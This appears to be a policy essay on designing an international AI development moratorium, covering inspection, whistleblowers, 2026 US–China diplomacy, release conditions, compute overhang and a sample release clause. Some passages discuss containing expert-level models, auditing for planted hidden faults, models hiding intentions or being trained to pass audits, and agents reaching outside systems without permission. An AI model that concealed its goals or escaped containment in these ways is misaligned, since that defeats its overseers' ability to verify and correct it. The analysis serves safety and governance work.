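People can reveal violations that equipment misses. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998^200, or 33 percent, which is just enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's agreement. Inspectors could raise that chance by interviewing staff without managers present and offering safety abroad to those who come forward.

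Whistleblowers offer less protection as AI takes over research. If 20 people could run the same project with AI agents, the chance of a report would fall to 4 percent. The protection also varies by country. An employee who exposes a state secret in China risks far more than one who reports an American company to an American regulator, so the two countries would not be equally likely to learn of each other's violations.

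#### Research on algorithms

Inspectors will find algorithm research harder to detect than training. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas many better algorithms come from experiments on a small cluster. A country could keep such an algorithm secret until the moratorium ended, and counting chips would not reveal it. If the country later cheated during the moratorium, the algorithm would also let it catch up sooner.

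Interviews are one way to look for such work. Requiring countries to publish all AI research would also make violations easier to recognise, because any secret project would be one, though inspectors would still have to find it. But publication also helps the follower catch up with the leader, and in Gan's model closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's most detailed proposal for an agreement is a 2026 scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In 2035 they halt development at the level of top human experts, then restart it in 2040. During the halt, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is transparent. The MIRI draft agreement also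 relies on monitoring by both countries, but it would stop development at a much lower level of capability.

The six years between the agreement and the halt would give engineers time to develop the hardware that inspectors need, and give both governments practice with each other's inspectors before the stakes were highest. But some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate software engineering before 2029. If they are right, the most dangerous period could begin before the agreement does.

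The halt in Plan A would last five years, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic example. Gan concludes that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety research would decide whether the plan held for that long. The AI Futures Project adds measures against overhang in case the agreement collapses.

Two governments would take longer to agree on auditors than one would take to choose them, and each might demand deeper access than a domestic regulator needs. If a crisis forced them to stop the research before they had prepared, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips, because they could not yet verify a milder limit. Customers would then lose existing AI services, which most proposals try to avoid. Even governments that hope never to use verification should prepare it early, because it would make a sudden agreement much less disruptive.

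### Diplomacy in 2026

On September 21, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds.

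Such an institution could eventually run a conditional moratorium, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement does not openly propose a slowdown. The United States, China and Britain were among the countries that had not signed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most of the countries with the leading laboratories had therefore not signed.

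The next day at the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre's (2026) statement for the Future of Life Institute. Trump was more willing to deal with China directly, and later that week he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is misleading, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

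In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue at a summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held the formal session the White House promised. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no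 written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, but perhaps not by much. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. American officials have to weigh a gain of that size against the harm to the talks that any agreement would depend on. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen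 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, and shared testing methods could become a basis for matched safety research. But the US and Chinese governments have not announced any plan to declare chips, admit inspectors or limit training. Other countries can still help prepare for an agreement by investing more in hardware verification, as Brakel has urged governments to do.

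## Deciding when the moratorium ends

The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead postpone superintelligence until people had developed proper safeguards, which could take decades and cannot be scheduled in advance.

| Release condition | Who has to make the case | What would satisfy it | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone who wants the moratorium to continue | The passage of time | Always |
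| An accepted safety case | The developer | Evidence that a particular model or training run is acceptably safe | Yes, unless "acceptably" comes to mean "certainly" |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Anyone who wants to restart | Agreement among experts and among voters | Perhaps never, unless the law explains how to measure it |
| A regulator's judgment | Whoever the statute names | Whatever convinces the regulator | Yes, but the regulator can also keep refusing |

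A fixed end date is hard to dispute, and companies can plan around it. But it doesn't depend on what researchers have learned. A six-month moratorium would also be much shorter than the 17 months that Gan's scenario requires.

A safety case requires the developer to show that its research is safe, so a company that produces no evidence remains under the moratorium. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) doubts that anyone could meet this requirement if it demanded proof. He thinks that without a breakthrough in interpretability, companies might be unable for decades to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions.

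Regulators have good reason not to require proof, but they can ask for something weaker that testers can measure. For example, researchers could plant hidden faults in some models and ask auditors to find them. Auditors who miss one in 20 such faults would find all 59 out of 59 less than 5 percent of the time (0.95^59). A perfect score on 59 faults is therefore fairly strong evidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. Equally strong evidence that they miss fewer than one in 100 would require a perfect score on 299. Either result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and faults that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find.

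The standard for lifting a moratorium can also depend on what lifting it would allow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario, explains that the scenario lets companies run models as capable as top human experts before anyone is sure they are aligned. It relies on containment for safety. Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies monitor the models. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the scenario requires much better evidence of alignment before one is built.

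Consensus is harder to turn into a rule. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour member of Britain's House of Lords, repeats the two conditions of the 2025 statement without explaining who would measure them. A law could require the agreement of four fifths of a named panel of scientists, followed by a vote in the legislature. People would fight over who sits on the panel, but they would know when it had agreed. It is fair to require public support for a decision that affects everyone, but that support cannot replace technical evidence, because voters cannot check a model themselves.

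A regulator can weigh evidence that the moratorium's drafters didn't foresee. But people blame regulators more for disasters than for benefits that never arrived, so a cautious official may keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. Matthew Barnett gives the example of American nuclear power. Companies may legally build reactors, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly, he argues, because regulators kept tightening the rules. High construction costs and cheap gas were also major causes.

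### A moratorium that never ends, or ends too soon

In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that the law would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. Governments might intend an indefinite ban from the start, make the rules so strict that they amount to one, or keep extending a temporary measure. Germany declared a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 that became part of a complete phase-out.

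The German case is weaker evidence than it looks, because parliament had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. His other examples also fit his categories less neatly than he suggests. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963, but the moratorium had collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. He lists the 2014 halt to gain-of-function funding among those that governments quickly lifted, but the United States adopted an open-ended ban in 2026. The first few years of a moratorium are evidently a poor guide to how it will end.

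His argument about enforcement is stronger. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if governments made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would make training cheaper still. He concludes that a moratorium lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the resulting distrust could outlast the moratorium. Governments could delay the problem by also restricting chip manufacturing and algorithm research, as the MIRI draft does.

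Astral Codex Ten also says any halt should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might also secretly build superintelligence after somewhat more than ten years. These are arguments against a halt of several decades, but weak ones against a halt of a year or two. Matthew Barnett is uncertain about a brief pause and opposes only an indefinite one.

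Commercial pressure could have the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company spending that much has a strong reason to call the evidence good enough, and the companies that halted work in 2026 decided for themselves when to resume. Chipmakers would lobby too. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, credits Nvidia's lobbying with the removal of American export controls on its chips.

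Supporters of a moratorium can reply that companies would keep earning money from existing models, and that the law can give the decision to people who gain nothing from a restart. The law can also make the moratorium continue unless somebody ends it. But people who fear a permanent ban object to that default, and the expiry date they would prefer makes an early end more likely. A drafter can partly satisfy both sides by letting companies resume only a small amount of research if the legislature fails to renew the moratorium, and still requiring evidence for anything further.

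### How much progress a moratorium stores up

If companies keep buying chips during the moratorium and their compute doubles every six months, they will have four times as much after a year. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute, they will then restart research at twice their old speed.

These assumptions matter a great deal. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, not six. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, a steeper relationship than the square root.

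| Length of moratorium | Compute, doubling every 6 months | Restart speed, square root | Restart speed, fivefold per tenfold | Compute, doubling every 9 months | Restart speed, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 6.9 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 8 times | 18 times | 16 times | 4 times |
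| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times | 127 times | 102 times | 10 times |

Overhang also shortens the delay that a moratorium achieves. Suppose that developers would reach some dangerous capability in 18 months without a moratorium, and that the speed of research doubles every year as compute grows. A one-year stop at the start moves the arrival to *T* years, where 2^*T* = 2^1.5 + 1, so *T* is 1.94 years, or about 23 months. The moratorium delays the capability by only five months, because developers then do the same research in 11 months instead of 18. If the supply of chips had not grown during the moratorium and had then grown as before, the capability would have arrived in month 30.

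AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a laboratory after a halt. It might catch up to where it would have been without the halt, or it might merely resume at its old rate. According to the essay, the truth is probably "somewhere in the middle". Five months out of twelve is one such case.

Historical precedents are of little help. The LessWrong post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* searched for historical cases and found that the effect was uncommon. Land speed records showed a partial, short-lived overhang, and the growth of the US Navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar. Neither resembles AI very closely, because customers would keep paying for new AI chips during a moratorium.

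In Gan's model, a fast restart can help by shortening people's exposure to dangerous systems. But Matthew Barnett points out that overhang may make governments reluctant to end the moratorium at all, because they can foresee the jump in capabilities that would follow, and that jump grows with every extension.

### Limiting chips and restarting in stages

The most direct remedy is to slow the supply of chips during the moratorium. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that this would also slow AI progress in general. It assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute, an assumption with limited experimental support. It estimates that, under OpenAI's projection of its compute, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend predicts.

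But better algorithms would let companies get more from the chips they already have. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* gives the example of an older model that may have cost around $43,000 to train; an equivalent now costs about $73. A limit on chips would also leave fewer for customers.

A staged restart limits how much of the stored compute companies can use at once. After the one-year moratorium in the first example, restricting research to a quarter of a company's chips would return research to its old speed. The regulator could then raise the share gradually. Stored-up algorithms need a separate limit, because a company could use several new methods in one run without using more compute. The AI Futures Project's scenario limits capability for this reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would raise that limit together until the halt in 2035.

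### Threatening to destroy the compute

In that scenario, the two countries restrain software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, reaching about 100 times its starting level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought compares the stored compute to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year could take about two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040.

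The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China would each destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them an encrypted message.

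The threat is credible only if a country would carry it out, and Forethought doubts that it would. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would here stop China from punishing an American violation, since the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. China could keep them by joining the race instead. The attacks would also have to destroy both countries' chip factories and robots, which could otherwise replace the lost compute quickly, so both countries would lose most of their economies. The punishment would have to happen within days. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval, but people would then have to trust AI with bombs while they are still working out whether it is trustworthy.

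*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but a panel of quarrelling experts would have to decide whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on chips might also destroy everyone's compute just to gain an advantage.

Forethought leans towards reversing the scenario by freezing chips first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. It is not sure that this is safer, because software leaks to secret projects more easily and models improved this way may reason in forms that people cannot read. Its best argument for freezing chips first is that governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them. How much this matters depends on the danger without a moratorium. A faster intelligence explosion adds little danger if catastrophe was 99 percent likely anyway, but if it was 10 percent likely,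 a badly designed moratorium could leave the world worse off than having none.

### A sample release clause

The numbers in this clause are starting points for negotiation.

1. The agency reviews the moratorium every six months and publishes its reasons for continuing it. The moratorium expires after 24 months unless the legislature renews it, for at most 12 months at a time. If it expires, developers may enter the first stage without the evidence in paragraph 2, but not any later stage.
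2. A developer that wants to enter a stage submits a safety case and bears the burden of proof. Outside auditors must have found all the hidden faults in a test of at least 59. A separate team, using the developer's best model, must have tried for 90 days to break the containment and failed.
3. In the first stage, a developer may use as much compute for research as it did before the moratorium. Each later stage lasts at least six months and doubles that amount. Training stops whenever a model passes the stage's capability ceiling or an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and resumes when the agency has found the cause.
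4. Three teams review each safety case separately. If all three accept it, the developer may proceed. If two or more object, it may not. If one objects, a fourth team, which the agency has drawn by lot, tests the disputed point within 90 days and decides.

The review date fails if legislators renew the moratorium out of habit, as Congress has done since 2015 with its budget ban on edited embryos. The review date can also fail if legislators deadlock, because the first stage would then open even if safety research had achieved nothing, leaving the capability ceiling as the main protection.

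The evidence standard may reject good auditors. Auditors who miss only one planted fault in 100 on average still have a 45 percent chance of missing at least one in a test of 59, and so failing. Allowing one miss in a test of 93 gives the same assurance and lets those auditors pass about three times in four. A more serious problem is that developers could learn what planted faults look like and train their models to pass. The agency should keep the faults secret and change them each time, but nobody can be sure that they resemble the fault the audits are meant to find.

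The stages would work poorly if a company's chips doubled every six months, because the number of chips would grow as fast as the company's allowance. After a one-year moratorium, three quarters of the chips would remain unavailable for research at every stage, and the company could use them all at once when the last stage ended. To prevent this, the law would have to limit new chips as well, or let the allowance catch up gradually. Stopping work after every incident also gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so the clause depends on protecting employees who report them.

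The rule on disagreement is a compromise between two simpler ones. Suppose that each team wrongly accepts a dangerous case 10 percent of the time, wrongly rejects a safe one equally often, and makes its mistakes independently:

| Rule | Dangerous cases approved | Safe cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three teams must accept | 0.1% | 73% |
| Two of the three must accept | 2.8% | 97% |
| A fourth team decides if one objects | 0.4% | 95% |

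The advantage shrinks if the teams tend to make the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project would instead average the assessors' estimates of risk. Estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 4 percent average 1.5 percent, so if the limit were 1 percent, one alarmed assessor could block a company. Blocking it may be right if that assessor has found something the others missed, but no one can tell that from the average.

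Two governments have no arbiter that both would obey. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether to ban models that keep learning on the job, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes by raw power, and would not make their economies vulnerable to a rival without a better way to resolve them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replies that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invites better ideas. One option is to keep a disputed ceiling in place until both governments agree to raise it, though either could then prolong the moratorium indefinitely by refusing.
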